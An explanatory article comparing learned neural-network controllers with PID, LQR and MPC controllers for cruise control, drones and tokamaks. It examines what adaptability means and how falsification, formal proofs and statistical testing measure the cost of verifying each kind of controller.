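# Adaptability versus reliability in AI-driven control: the cost of verifying learned controllers

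## What is a learned controller, and what does verifying one mean?

In a cyber-physical system, software monitors a physical process through sensors and controls it through actuators. Cars, aircraft, wind turbines and chemical reactors depend on such systems. The controller is the part of the software that decides what to do next. Engineers have traditionally designed it from a mathematical model of the process or by adjusting a few numbers until the process behaved well. A learned controller instead gets its behaviour from training. It is usually a neural network, which is a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A training algorithm sets these parameters from recorded examples or by trial and error in a simulator.

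Learned controllers attract interest mainly because training can produce good behaviour in situations that are hard to model. The common objection is that a trained network is harder to verify, meaning that it takes more work to show that the system will behave acceptably. "Adaptive", "verify" and "cost" each have more than one meaning in this field, so assessing that objection requires some care with these words.

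### The control loop

*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of learned and traditional controllers, divides a cyber-physical system into a plant and a controller. The plant is the physical process, and its next state depends on its current state and the controller's command. Sensors report the new state, the controller computes another command, and actuators such as motors, valves or brakes carry it out. Because each command changes the state from which the controller computes the next one, small errors can grow or die away over many steps, so judging the system requires examining the plant as well as the controller.

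Adaptive cruise control is a convenient example, since the same car with the same safety rule recurs in much of the literature. In MathWorks' *Adaptive Cruise Control System Using Model Predictive Control*, a worked example from the company that makes the simulation software Simulink, a car follows another in the same lane. A radar measures the gap and the difference in speed. The controller works in steps of 0.1 s and outputs an acceleration between −3 and 2 m/s². The plant is the motion of the cars, and the lead car's acceleration is an outside input that the controller cannot influence. The driver sets a speed, here 30 m/s (108 km/h), and the car holds it as long as the gap is at least

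safe distance = 10 + 1.4 × speed,

with distance in metres and speed in metres per second. At 30 m/s the safe distance is 52 m; at 20 m/s it is 38 m. When the gap falls below the safe distance, the controller switches from holding the speed to restoring the gap.

### How a controller chooses an action

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control works from the error *e*, the difference between the desired value and the measured one. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, give the command as

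u = kp·e + ki·∫e dt + kd·de/dt.

The kp term responds to the present error, the ki term to the accumulated past error, and the kd term to the error's rate of change, which serves as a crude forecast. When the task is only to hold a speed, the integral term handles hills, because the error accumulates until the throttle is open far enough to cancel the slope. In Åström and Murray's simulation of a 4° slope, even a gently tuned controller loses only about 1.3 m/s. On a 6° slope the throttle reaches its limit while the integral keeps growing, so the car later overshoots its set speed and doesn't settle until 35 s after the hill began. Engineers call this windup and have standard remedies for it. PID has three numbers to set and is widely used. Åström and Murray quote a 2002 survey of over eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97% of regulatory controllers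 used it.

To design a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the engineer models the next state as a linear function of the current state and the command, and chooses a cost function that adds up squared deviations from the target and squared control effort. UW CTRL's *Linear Quadratic Regulator*, a chapter of online course notes, derives the command that minimises the total, u = −Kx, where x is the state and K is a set of gains computed beforehand. For cruise control, the state could be the error in the gap and the difference in speed. With made-up gains of 0.1 and 0.5, a car that is 4 m too close and closing at 2 m/s would brake at 0.1 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.4 m/s². The method does not account for physical limits, so if the formula gives 5 m/s² of braking and the car can deliver only 3, the derivation no longer applies. The calculation also yields a stability proof. The remaining cost is a quadratic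 function of the state that falls as the system runs, rather like the energy of a pendulum with friction, so it serves as a Lyapunov function, a certificate that the state returns to its target.

Model predictive control (MPC) also uses a model, but it optimises while the car is driving. In the cruise controller that Song and colleagues tested, a linear model predicts how both cars will move over a limited time ahead, and the controller searches for the acceleration that best maintains the safe distance. It applies the first part of the resulting plan, then measures again and replans. The search includes limits on acceleration or distance as constraints. In *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both methods, Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) point out that MPC can guarantee its constraints only with respect to a particular model. If the model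 assumes dry tarmac and the road is icy, the guarantee does not cover the real car.

Reinforcement learning (RL) does most of its computing before use. It produces a policy, which Reiter and colleagues describe as an explicit function of the state. The algorithm improves the function's parameters by interacting with an environment and observing the penalties. MathWorks' *Train DDPG Agent for Adaptive Cruise Control* shows the steps for the same car. The algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), trains two networks. The actor computes an acceleration from three measurements, and the critic estimates the future reward from a given state and action. Each practice run, or episode, lasts up to 60 simulated seconds and begins with the lead car at a random position. At every step the actor outputs an acceleration, the algorithm adds random noise so that it also tries unfamiliar actions,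 and the simulator returns the next state and a reward. The algorithm corrects the critic using the rewards it received, and shifts the actor's parameters towards actions that the critic rates more highly. Training ends after 500 episodes, which take several minutes to compute. After that the controller adds no noise, so the same measurements always produce the same acceleration.

The reward at each step is

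−(0.1 × (speed error)² + (previous acceleration)²) + bonus,

where the bonus is 1 if the car is within 0.5 m/s of its target speed and 0 otherwise. A car that is 2 m/s off target and has just accelerated at 1 m/s² scores −1.4. A car that is 0.4 m/s off and has not been accelerating scores about 0.98. The gap appears nowhere in this formula, nor is it among the actor's inputs. It acts only through the target speed, which drops to the lead car's speed (if that is lower) when the gap is too short. Song and colleagues used a reward that penalises a short gap directly. Either way, training improves a total score over simulated episodes, whereas a safety requirement has to hold in every single run. A high score is weak evidence of safety, and the requirement needs a check of its own.

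Some learned controllers are trained by imitation. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of a yearly competition in proving such systems safe, and it includes a vehicle-steering network trained to imitate an MPC controller. The report's cruise control network has five layers of 20 neurons and fewer than 2,000 parameters. That is very few by the standards of modern AI, but many more than the three gains of a PID controller.

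### Three meanings of "adaptive"

"Adaptive" in "adaptive cruise control" means only that the car changes its speed with the traffic, which all four methods can do. When people call learned controllers more adaptable, they usually mean one of three other things.

A frozen controller is a learned controller whose parameters no longer change once it is in use. It can still be adaptable in the sense of handling a broad range of conditions. A single frozen network may cope with light and heavy traffic, hills, and gentle and hard braking, provided that its training covered something similar. Because its parameters are fixed, engineers test the same function that later drives the car.

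Another is adjustment within a designed rule, which traditional controllers have offered for decades. *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review, cites a cruise controller by Hidayatullah and Juang that uses gain scheduling for a car whose mass varies. In gain scheduling, an engineer prepares gains for different conditions, and the controller selects among them as conditions change. Åström and Murray describe automatic tuning of PID controllers. An operator presses a button, the controller makes the process oscillate slightly, and a formula gives new gains based on the oscillation's size and period. Normal control then resumes with those gains fixed. Because engineers write these rules, they can work out in advance which settings the rules may produce.

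The most ambitious sense is online learning, in which the controller keeps changing its parameters while it operates, for instance as a car's brakes wear. The controller driving the car a month after release may then differ from the one engineers tested, so it may be unverified unless a proof covers the adaptation law itself.

Most measured comparisons concern frozen controllers. For each of nine systems, Song and colleagues trained RL controllers with different algorithms and settings and kept the best one for their tests. The networks in the competition that Sasaki and colleagues report are also fixed. These results are relevant to whether a broadly trained network is harder to verify than a designed control law, but they offer very little evidence about controllers that keep learning.

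### Writing a requirement that a computer can check

"Keep a safe distance" is too vague for a testing tool. Researchers often write requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), which Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe as an extension of older temporal logics to real-valued signals in continuous time. A formula starts from inequalities about measured quantities. It joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and with the time operators "always", "eventually" and "until", each over a stated interval. The cruise control requirement becomes:

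always, from 0 to 5 s: gap − (10 + 1.4 × speed) ≥ 0.

*OVERT* (2021), which presents a verification algorithm for neural network controllers, uses the same inequality over 55 time steps. "Eventually" suits a different kind of requirement, such as that the car must return to its set speed at some point in the next 20 s.

STL gives each run a robustness value as well as a pass or fail. The value measures how far the run is from violating the requirement, and a negative value means a violation. For an "always" requirement, it is the smallest margin at any moment of the interval. Suppose a car travels at a steady 30 m/s and needs a gap of 52 m. If the gap shrinks to 58 m at its closest, the robustness value is 58 − 52 = 6. If it shrinks to 49 m, the value is −3.

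When the speed varies, the margin is not necessarily smallest when the cars are closest. A car 45 m behind another at 24 m/s has a margin of 1.4 m. If it slows to 20 m/s as the gap closes to 40 m, its margin rises to 2 m.

The two cars can violate this requirement while far from crashing. At a robustness value of −3, they are still 49 m apart. The number of violations in a test can therefore reflect how strict the requirement is as much as how dangerous the driving is.

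### Falsification, proof and statistics

Falsification uses repeated simulation to search for an input that makes the system violate its requirement. In cruise control, the input is the lead car's acceleration over time. The basic algorithm, as described by Song and colleagues, simulates some random inputs and computes the robustness value for each, then chooses new inputs that are likely to lower the value. It stops at the first negative value or when its budget runs out. The method needs only the inputs and outputs of the simulation, so engineers can apply the same tool to a PID controller and to a neural network.

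A successful search gives engineers a concrete violating run that they can replay and study. Simulators make numerical errors, so the team behind the verification tool CORA, one of the entrants that Sasaki and colleagues describe, recomputes any such run with rigorous bounds before accepting it. Falsification that finds no counterexample does not guarantee correctness, as Manganaris and colleagues point out, because the dangerous manoeuvre may lie in a case that the search did not test.

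Because the searches involve chance, researchers repeat them. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026), for example, reports aggregate results over ten runs for each requirement. A common summary is the falsification rate, the share of repeated searches that find a violation within a fixed budget. If eight searches out of ten find one, the rate is 80%. Because the search looks for the lead car's worst behaviour, this doesn't mean that 80% of journeys would be unsafe. The rate also depends on the search algorithm, so a low rate may mean that the controller is safe or that the search is ineffective.

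Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model meets a requirement for every input and starting state in a stated set. In the cruise control problem from Sasaki and colleagues, the lead car starts 79 to 100 m ahead at about 32 m/s and suddenly brakes at about 2 m/s², while the following car starts at about 30 m/s. A verification tool has to show that the gap stays above the safe distance for 5 s from every possible starting point. Simulations can't show this, however many are run, because there are infinitely many starting points. The tool typically computes a set that contains every state the system could reach, then checks that the whole set is safe. This test is mild, since a simple calculation shows that a car that held its speed would still have about 15 m to spare at the end. The proof therefore mainly rules out a network that accelerates at the wrong moment.

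A proof applies only to the model of the car, and the choice of model can change the result. *NNV* (2020), a paper on another verification tool, reports that a learned cruise controller was safe with the linear car model on which it had trained but unsafe with a nonlinear model, for the same range of starting speeds of the lead car.

Guarantees can also be limited in time. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, note that methods based on reachable sets give guarantees over a finite period, while certificates may cover unlimited time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) contains a proof for cruise control that covers unlimited time. It requires that twice the maximum braking times the gap is at least the square of the relative speed, which means that an emergency stop would still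 work. With braking of 3 m/s² and a closing speed of 12 m/s, the gap must be at least 24 m. If the condition holds before each decision, and the controller picks only from actions that preserve it, then it always holds. However, this requirement is weaker, because the proof rules out collisions but does not enforce the 52 m gap.

Proof tools can also fail to reach a verdict. In the competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), which tests networks without the surrounding control loop, a tool may prove a property, find a violation, or run out of time. A correct verdict earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and an incorrect verdict loses 150. A timeout reflects the tool's limits and doesn't indicate whether the controller is dangerous. Some verdicts depend on rounding, because different software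 can evaluate the same network slightly differently. The organisers therefore put counterexamples that meet the output conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate class.

Statistical testing estimates how often the system fails in ordinary use. Engineers draw starting states and lead-car behaviour at random from a distribution that is supposed to resemble real driving, run the system many times and count the failures. Tran and Xiang mention an early version of this method for neural networks and stress that its results are only probabilistic. If *n* independent runs produce no failure, then with 95% confidence the probability of failure is below about 3/*n*. It therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to support a figure of one in a thousand, and about 3 million to support one in a million. The formula is the same for any controller, so this method needs exactly as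 many runs for a neural network as for a PID controller. If the engineers leave a rare situation out of the distribution, it has no influence on the estimate.

### What "verification cost" can mean

Researchers use "cost" for at least three quantities, and a controller can look cheap by one and expensive by another.

The time to find a violation is the number of simulations, or the minutes of computing, before a falsification tool reaches a negative robustness value. A low figure is usually a sign of a poor controller. If a controller never violates its requirement, the search always uses its whole budget, and a longer search would only use more computation.

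The time to complete a proof depends on the tool, the size of the starting set, the time span the proof covers and the margin the controller leaves. Suppose a tool's approximations can underestimate the smallest possible gap by up to 5 m. The tool can still prove a controller safe if its robustness value is at least 6 in every run, but not if the value sometimes falls to 2. A cautious controller can therefore take a long time to falsify but little time to prove safe, so ranking controllers by search time may reverse their ranking by proof time.

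The evidence needed for approval is everything a company or regulator wants to see before the system goes into use. It includes test results, perhaps proofs, written requirements, a justification of the test distribution and a record of how the controller was developed. Much of the work of producing it takes engineers' time rather than computing time. A proof that a computer completes in ten seconds adds little until someone has shown, using measurements from the road, that its model resembles the real car.

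## What do learned controllers gain over traditional ones?

Some of the closest comparisons between learned and traditional controllers come from drones and fusion experiments. A racing drone flies near the limit of its motors, where a small error can end in a crash. A fusion plasma is unstable, and many magnets have to act on it together within milliseconds. The evidence in both fields comes from simulations and research laboratories rather than commercial operation. It suggests that learned controllers do have an advantage, though a narrower one than "more adaptable" implies.

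### Drone racing

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, tested an RL policy against two methods from optimal control, the model-based family that includes LQR and MPC. The task was to fly through a series of gates in a fixed order as fast as possible. In trajectory tracking, an optimiser first spends hours computing the fastest possible flight, including where the drone should be at every instant, and an MPC controller then follows that schedule. Contouring control also follows a path, but it decides during the flight how fast to move along it. The RL policy has neither a path nor a schedule. Its reward at each step is

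(previous distance to the next gate) − (new distance) − 0.01 × (rotation rate),

with a penalty of 10 for a collision and a bonus of 10 for finishing. A drone that gets 0.2 m closer to the gate while rotating at 5 rad/s earns 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15.

The team designed all three controllers with the same simple model of the drone, then tested them on that model with random changes in thrust and drag, in a more realistic aerodynamic simulation, and on a real drone. The table gives the average lap time and success rate.

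| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | RL policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulation | no finish, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | no finish, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

On the simple model, the RL policy was the slowest of the three, but its advantage was that it always finished. The fastest possible flight uses all the thrust the motors can deliver, so a drone that drifts off schedule has no spare thrust to recover. The tracking controller still steers towards the scheduled position, which can make the drone cut a corner and hit a gate.

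Both traditional methods do better at lower speeds. Song, Romero and colleagues cite earlier real flights in which trajectory tracking, with a lower limit on thrust, succeeded every time at 6.12 s per lap. Contouring control averaged 5.8 s after a human expert had tuned it at the track. An 85% success rate at 5.35 s may win races, but a delivery company would presumably prefer 100% at 6.12 s. On a more powerful drone, the RL policy completed all 15 of its test laps, and on another track it beat three professional pilots. A motion-capture system helped it there by giving it an almost perfect position estimate, with less delay than the pilots had.

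The study's most useful experiment tested where the advantage came from. The team trained a network on the MPC controller's objective, which was to stay close to the scheduled flight. The network followed the schedule less accurately than MPC did, and both failed in the realistic simulation. The team then used the same RL algorithm to train a network on the gate reward, without varying the drone during training, and this network passed every gate in both simulators. RL therefore did better because it could optimise a more suitable objective, not because it was better than MPC at optimising a given one. MPC has to solve its optimisation problem many times a second, which in practice requires a smooth and preferably convex objective, and the gate reward is neither. Extra computing before the flight doesn't explain the result, because trajectory tracking had hours of it, while the policy that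 raced the pilots trained in ten minutes.

### Comparisons with equal tuning

When the task itself is to follow a path, tracking error is a reasonable objective, and much of this advantage should disappear. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) tested this in simulation in *Leveling the Playing Field*, using a geometric controller, a standard traditional design for drones. One of its loops turns the position error into a desired acceleration, and another tilts the drone to produce that acceleration. The controller's behaviour is set by eight gains.

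Kunapuli and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had favoured reinforcement learning (RL). In all four RL papers in their survey that compared a network with a geometric controller, the researchers had optimised only the network for the task's objective. Some had tuned the geometric controller for hovering and then tested it on fast manoeuvres. Others had left out its feedforward terms, which use the upcoming path to prepare the drone for a turn. Kunapuli and colleagues gave both controllers the same reward, the same practice paths and the same preview of the next ten points, and used a search algorithm to choose the geometric controller's eight gains.

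The gap between the network and the geometric controller became small. Out of a maximum reward of 15, the network scored 14.2 and the geometric controller 13.4 on an ordinary drone. On a drone with a rigid arm, they scored 13.6 and 13.8. The paper concludes that the geometric controller earns more reward, but its figures support this only for the drone with the arm. The two differ more clearly in how their errors change over time. The network recovers faster from a large disturbance but keeps a small permanent error, while the geometric controller's error shrinks to zero.

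The advantage of a learned controller is much larger on some tasks than on others. In a ball-catching test with about 1.1 s to reach the ball, a neural network caught every ball and a geometric controller caught 37%. With 2 s available, they caught 99% and 97% respectively. Part of the difference arose because the network could observe the end of the drone's arm, while the geometric controller could observe only the drone's centre of mass. A network restricted to the centre of mass still caught 75% in the 1.1 s test, twice as many as the geometric controller. Kunapuli and colleagues suspect that the geometric controller's fixed two-loop structure limits very agile movement.

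Tuning can reverse the ranking of traditional controllers. Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026), in *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons*, simulated PID, LQR, MPC and sliding-mode control on the same drone. Sliding-mode control had the largest average error with its original settings, but the smallest after each controller had received twelve tuning attempts. That lead depended partly on a wider search range for one of its gains, so tuning still involves judgement when every controller gets the same number of attempts. If a neural network outperforms an untuned traditional controller, the result is therefore weak evidence that learning caused the improvement.

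### Plasma control

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that confines a very hot plasma with magnetic fields. Its controller sets the voltages or currents of the magnet coils to hold the plasma's current, position and shape. Most machines use PID loops or close relatives. Degrave and colleagues showed in 2022 that a reinforcement learning (RL) policy could control the plasma on TCV, a Swiss tokamak. Tracey and colleagues built on that work (*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, 2023), but conceded that RL still had significant drawbacks compared with traditional feedback. They sought to improve its accuracy, steady-state error and training time. Their changes improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation, and experiments on TCV supported these results. RL has since controlled the magnets of at least four other tokamaks, according to a list in *Reinforcement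 Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026).

Two recent studies on EXL-50U, a Chinese tokamak, directly compare learned controllers with the PID controllers that normally run it. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares them on the loop that stops the plasma from drifting up or down. In each of seven plasma pulses, PID was in control for 100 ms and the RL policy for the next 100 ms. Both typically kept the average error between 1 and 5 mm, and the RL policy used less coil voltage in every pulse. However, PID always came first, so a gradual change in the plasma could account for some of the difference.

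In their simulations, the ranking of the controllers depended on whether each one had an integral term. The score adds up the position error and gives later errors more weight, so lower is better. PID scored 6.7, the plain RL policy 14.1 and LQR 96.1. The LQR design had no integral term and never removed a constant offset. Adding an integral term, one of the oldest ideas in control engineering, lowered its score to 9.2. The same addition lowered the RL policy's score to 3.1, the best of all, while its voltage stayed below that of PID.

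*State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) describes a network trained by reinforcement learning (RL) that sets six voltages at once, where PID uses a separate loop for each quantity. The average error in the plasma's radial position fell from 16 mm with PID to 5 mm with RL, but the plasma current fluctuated more under RL, with a standard deviation of 7.4 kA against 4.5 kA. This is weak evidence because the comparison used only one pulse per controller.

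The experiment also illustrates the risk that a designer who writes a new objective directly will leave out something important. The reward covered only the plasma's current and position. The network learned to rely heavily on one pair of coils and to reduce the current in another. Guo and colleagues warn that this pattern may leave less margin for vertical stability in more demanding plasmas.

### Models, sensors and speed

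People often say that RL needs no model of the plant. This is true of the training algorithm in a limited sense. Many RL methods improve a policy by following an estimate of

the average over many runs of (total reward) × (sum over steps of ∇ log π(action | state)),

where π is the probability that the policy chooses an action, and ∇ gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely. The update strengthens the actions that occurred in high-scoring runs. Nothing in the formula describes how the plant moves, so the algorithm needs only recorded runs, and these can come from a simulator that is far too complicated for MPC to optimise during operation.

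The drone and tokamak policies described here all did their training runs in simulators, and a simulator is a model of the plant. Learning moves the model from the controller into training, where its errors still matter. Guo and colleagues trained with a linear model that treats the plasma as a rigid object. It describes plasmas that rest against a solid surface fairly well, but it omits the shape changes that matter in a divertor plasma, whose edge is set by the magnetic field. Their network could not fully sustain divertor plasmas. They report that training took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics card, compared with days or weeks for manual PID tuning, but that figure excludes the work of building and checking the simulator.

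A network can also use raw measurements that a traditional design would have to process first. On DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, the standard shape controller relies on software that reconstructs the plasma's boundary from magnetic measurements. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, replaced both the reconstruction and the PID loops with a small network that reads the sensors and commands 18 coils every 0.25 ms. Reconstruction codes of this kind take 1 to 2 ms per step. During training, the critic network had access to the true plasma shape but the actor did not, so the controller learned to work without it. In the second round of experiments, it kept the boundary within about 1.5 cm of its target and the centre within 1 cm. This shows that control without reconstruction is feasible, but not how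 the network compares with the standard controller.

One network can also cover many targets without new tuning for each. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise shaping on TCV with more flexibility than the usual planning tools, and simulations in which a single network controlled a diverse set of shapes. Adishchev and colleagues trained one policy to start up plasmas in a simulation of EAST, another Chinese tokamak, and tested it on 1,024 combinations of target shape, current and density. It formed a divertor plasma in 86% of them and held it to the end in 58%. At currents of 300 to 350 kA, a range included in training, it held the plasma to the end in only 28%. The researchers believe that many of the failed targets were not feasible without external heating. The test did not include a traditional controller, so it's hard to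 tell how many of the failures the network caused.

Learned controllers have a speed advantage over online optimisation, such as MPC, but not over traditional control in general. Guo and colleagues measured an average of 0.056 ms and a maximum of 0.413 ms per evaluation of their network, within a control cycle of 1 ms. MPC can take much longer, and a late command can be worse than a poor one. Dao and colleagues measured the computing delays of four MPC configurations and replayed them in simulated drone flights, with a new command due every 20 ms. The delays ended the flight for three of the four configurations on a desktop computer and for all four on a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer. Limiting the solver to 100 iterations eliminated every missed deadline, so poor configuration was part of the problem. PID is faster still because it needs only a few multiplications per step. Guo and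 colleagues left the fast vertical loop to PID for this reason, though Xing and colleagues later used a network for that loop on the same machine.

### Behaviour outside the training conditions

Some evidence favours learned controllers when the plant changes. In the racing study, the RL policy coped with aerodynamic effects that its training model lacked, while both traditional methods mostly failed. Kunapuli and colleagues varied the mass, inertia and thrust of their simulated drone by up to 20%. The reward fell from 14.2 to 13.3 for a network trained only on the standard drone, and from 13.4 to 12.0 for the geometric controller. Training on varied drones, a technique called domain randomisation, raised the network's reward slightly, to 13.6. The difference between the controllers is modest and depends on the measure, because the typical position error grew by only about 5 mm for either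 one.

A change in the kind of dynamics had a much larger effect. Real motors take a moment to reach a new speed, and Kunapuli and colleagues trained one network in a simulator without this delay. When they tested it with realistic motors, its reward fell to 2.9 and its typical position error was 0.86 m. It had probably learned to switch the motors abruptly between extremes, which works only if they respond instantly. A geometric controller tuned in the same simplified simulator scored 12.7. When training included motor delay, the network scored 13.1 and was again slightly ahead. The racing policy still worked after its own change of dynamics, but the two studies used different drones, rewards and tracks, so comparing them can't show why.

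The fusion experiments show a milder version of this weakness. Subbotin and colleagues used one of the DIII-D networks on a plasma with continuous heating at 7.5 MW, although it had been trained on a plasma that received only short bursts at 2 MW. It kept control, but with larger errors that disappeared when the heating stopped. For the later networks, they changed how the simulator handled plasma pressure during training, after which variations in heating had no visible effect on the plasma's position. On EXL-50U, the vertical controller of Xing and colleagues worked well while the plasma current was steady and visibly worse once the current began to fall. PID might have performed poorly there too, since it often leaves vertical oscillations of about 5 cm in that machine's divertor plasmas.

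Learned robot policies also tend to perform poorly outside their training conditions, which Manganaris and colleagues describe as a well-known weakness. A frozen network can handle a new mass or a gust of wind only if the responses it has already learned still push the system in the right direction. An integral term counteracts any lasting error, whatever the cause, which may be why adding one helped the network on EXL-50U so much.

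Learning can also adjust a traditional controller instead of replacing it. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026) trained policies that change the gains of a PID controller, or the weights in an MPC objective, at every step within fixed limits. They tested these combined controllers on a simple simulated plant whose sensor readings were subject to noise, delays and deliberate attacks, such as a signal that drifts or freezes. The combined controllers had lower average errors than the ordinary ones, but none had the lowest error, the least computation and the best recovery from attacks. The paper doesn't describe how the ordinary controllers were tuned, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

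A frozen controller's adaptability depends largely on which variations its designers put into the simulator. In several of these tests, a network handled varied conditions better than a traditional controller with fixed gains. But the designers have to anticipate those conditions, much as an engineer does when preparing a gain schedule, and the motor-delay test shows how badly a network can fail when they miss something important.

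## What happened when the same systems were tested with both kinds of controller?

The drone and fusion experiments measured how well each controller did its job, not whether a learned controller's mistakes are harder to find. Two teams studied that question by running falsification tools on the same plants with both kinds of controller, and both concluded that the tools work less well on learned controllers. Their data give this conclusion only limited support, partly because some of the traditional controllers were very easy to falsify.

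### Nine systems with two kinds of controller

Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) made the larger comparison. They collected nine Simulink models that already had traditional controllers and trained reinforcement learning (RL) controllers to replace them. Five of the traditional controllers use MPC, for cruise control, lane keeping, automatic parking, a chemical reactor and a rocket landing. The other four use PID or a close relative, and control an engine's fuel supply, a wind turbine, a steam condenser and a water tank. Companies keep most industrial models secret, so the team used published examples, many from MathWorks.

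Each system has a hard safety requirement that must hold throughout a stated period. The cruise control car must keep its safe distance for 50 s. The lane-keeping car must stay within 0.85 m of the centre line for 15 s. The condenser's pressure must stay within 0.5 of its target between 30 and 35 s. The team also measured average and maximum errors, the share of time the system was steady, and its recovery from disturbances. For some systems, they also checked that the controller did something useful, since a car that never moves can satisfy most safety rules.

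The traditional controllers came with the published models, but the team selected the learned ones from several trained variants. Because the tuning was unequal, a poor result for one of these PID controllers is weak evidence about PID in general.

The team first ran each controller on 100 random input signals. The traditional controllers did at least as well as the learned ones on hard safety in seven of the nine systems. They did worse on the condenser and the water tank, where the PID controllers oscillated and briefly overshot their limits. The learned controllers did worse in automatic parking and on the wind turbine. Song and colleagues suspect that it is hard to balance many requirements in a single reward function, because the rewards for some can overshadow the rest. The learned controllers were slightly more accurate, with good average errors in seven systems and good maximum errors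 in six, compared with five on each measure for the traditional controllers.

Random runs are a weak test for rare failures. Every cruise controller passed all 100 of its random runs, but by the 3/*n* rule that only supports a failure rate below about 3%. The falsification searches later found violations in every controller.

### What the searches found

Song and colleagues used two falsification tools, Breach and S-TaLiRo, with two search algorithms each. They ran Breach with CMA-ES and global Nelder–Mead, and S-TaLiRo with simulated annealing and SOAR. Simulated annealing repeatedly tries an input close to the current one. It moves there if the robustness value falls, and sometimes even if it rises, which helps it escape dead ends. Global Nelder–Mead keeps a small group of inputs and repeatedly tries to replace the worst of them. Each algorithm searched 30 times for a violation of the hard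 safety requirement, using up to 300 simulations per search.

Each number in the table is a total across the four algorithms, out of 120 searches. DDPG, the RL algorithm in the MathWorks cruise control example, has its own column because it is the only one with a controller for every system. Each number in the last column is for one other learned controller.

| System | Traditional | DDPG | Other learned controllers |
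|---|---|---|---|
| Steam condenser | 120 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Water tank | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Chemical reactor | 118 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Lane keeping | 111 | 0 | 117, 119, 118 |
| Wind turbine | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Rocket landing | 58 | 120 | – |
| Cruise control | 21 | 2 | 41, 11 |
| Fuel control | 20 | 0 | 40, 34 |
| Automatic parking | 0 | 120 | 120 |

Neither kind of controller did better on every system. The searches found violations only in the traditional controller for the condenser, reactor, wind turbine and water tank, and only in the learned controllers for automatic parking. In lane keeping, the result depended on the training algorithm. No search found a violation in the DDPG controller, but almost every search found one in three other learned controllers.

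Over all nine systems, the searches succeeded 60% of the time against traditional controllers and 22% of the time against DDPG controllers. The DDPG average combines two controllers that failed in every search, always in the first simulation, with others that failed in nearly none. The lower average therefore doesn't show that faults in learned controllers are generally harder to find.

The condenser's PID controller also failed in the first simulation of each of the 120 searches. If those first inputs were random, the 3/*n* rule implies that this controller fails on more than 97% of inputs. When a controller fails that often, finding a failure on the first try shows very little about how well the search works.

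The wind turbine's learned controllers did worse than its traditional one on hard safety in the random runs, yet 240 searches for violations by the learned controllers found none. Song and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the searches checked only the blade angle, while the turbine has other safety limits, including limits on torque and rotor speed. The learned controller sets the generator's torque, so the original PID loop presumably still controlled the blade angle. If so, the searches did little to test the learned part.

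### The effect of the search algorithm

The fuel control results show how much a falsification rate can depend on the search. The table gives the number of successful searches out of 30. PPO and A2C are two other RL algorithms.

| Search algorithm | Traditional | DDPG | PPO | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Nelder–Mead (Breach) | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| CMA-ES (Breach) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Simulated annealing (S-TaLiRo) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
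| SOAR (S-TaLiRo) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Breach found violations in two of the learned controllers but not in the traditional one, while S-TaLiRo did the opposite. An engineer using only one of these tools would therefore judge at least one unsafe controller safe, because a single confirmed violation proves a controller unsafe however many other searches fail. The Nelder–Mead searches needed only about seven simulations to falsify the PPO controller, so the fault was not well hidden. Nelder–Mead probably tries inputs that expose the fault early on, whereas simulated annealing starts elsewhere and does not reach them within 300 simulations.

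According to *RQ2*, a web supplement to the study, searches that fail on learned controllers do so partly because of the choice of algorithm and partly because these controllers produce more local minima and more points without a derivative. A local minimum is an input that looks like the worst case because every small change to it makes the run safer. Suppose the robustness value in cruise control falls from 6 to 2 as the lead car brakes harder, then rises to 5, then drops to −1 for one narrow range of braking. A search that accepts only improvements will stop at 2 and miss the violation.

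This could well happen with neural networks, but Song and colleagues did not measure the shape of the robustness values for either kind of controller. Traditional controllers can also produce abrupt changes, such as when a cruise controller switches from holding its speed to restoring the gap. The explanation also doesn't fit lane keeping, where the searches found violations in three of the learned controllers in at least 97% of attempts, slightly more often than in the traditional one.

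### Search time in lane keeping

The searches also found failures in those three lane-keeping controllers much sooner. Successful searches took an average of 262 to 1,006 s for the traditional controller, depending on the algorithm, and 3 to 82 s for the learned controllers that failed. If a longer search meant that a controller was harder to verify, the traditional controller would be the harder one to verify here.

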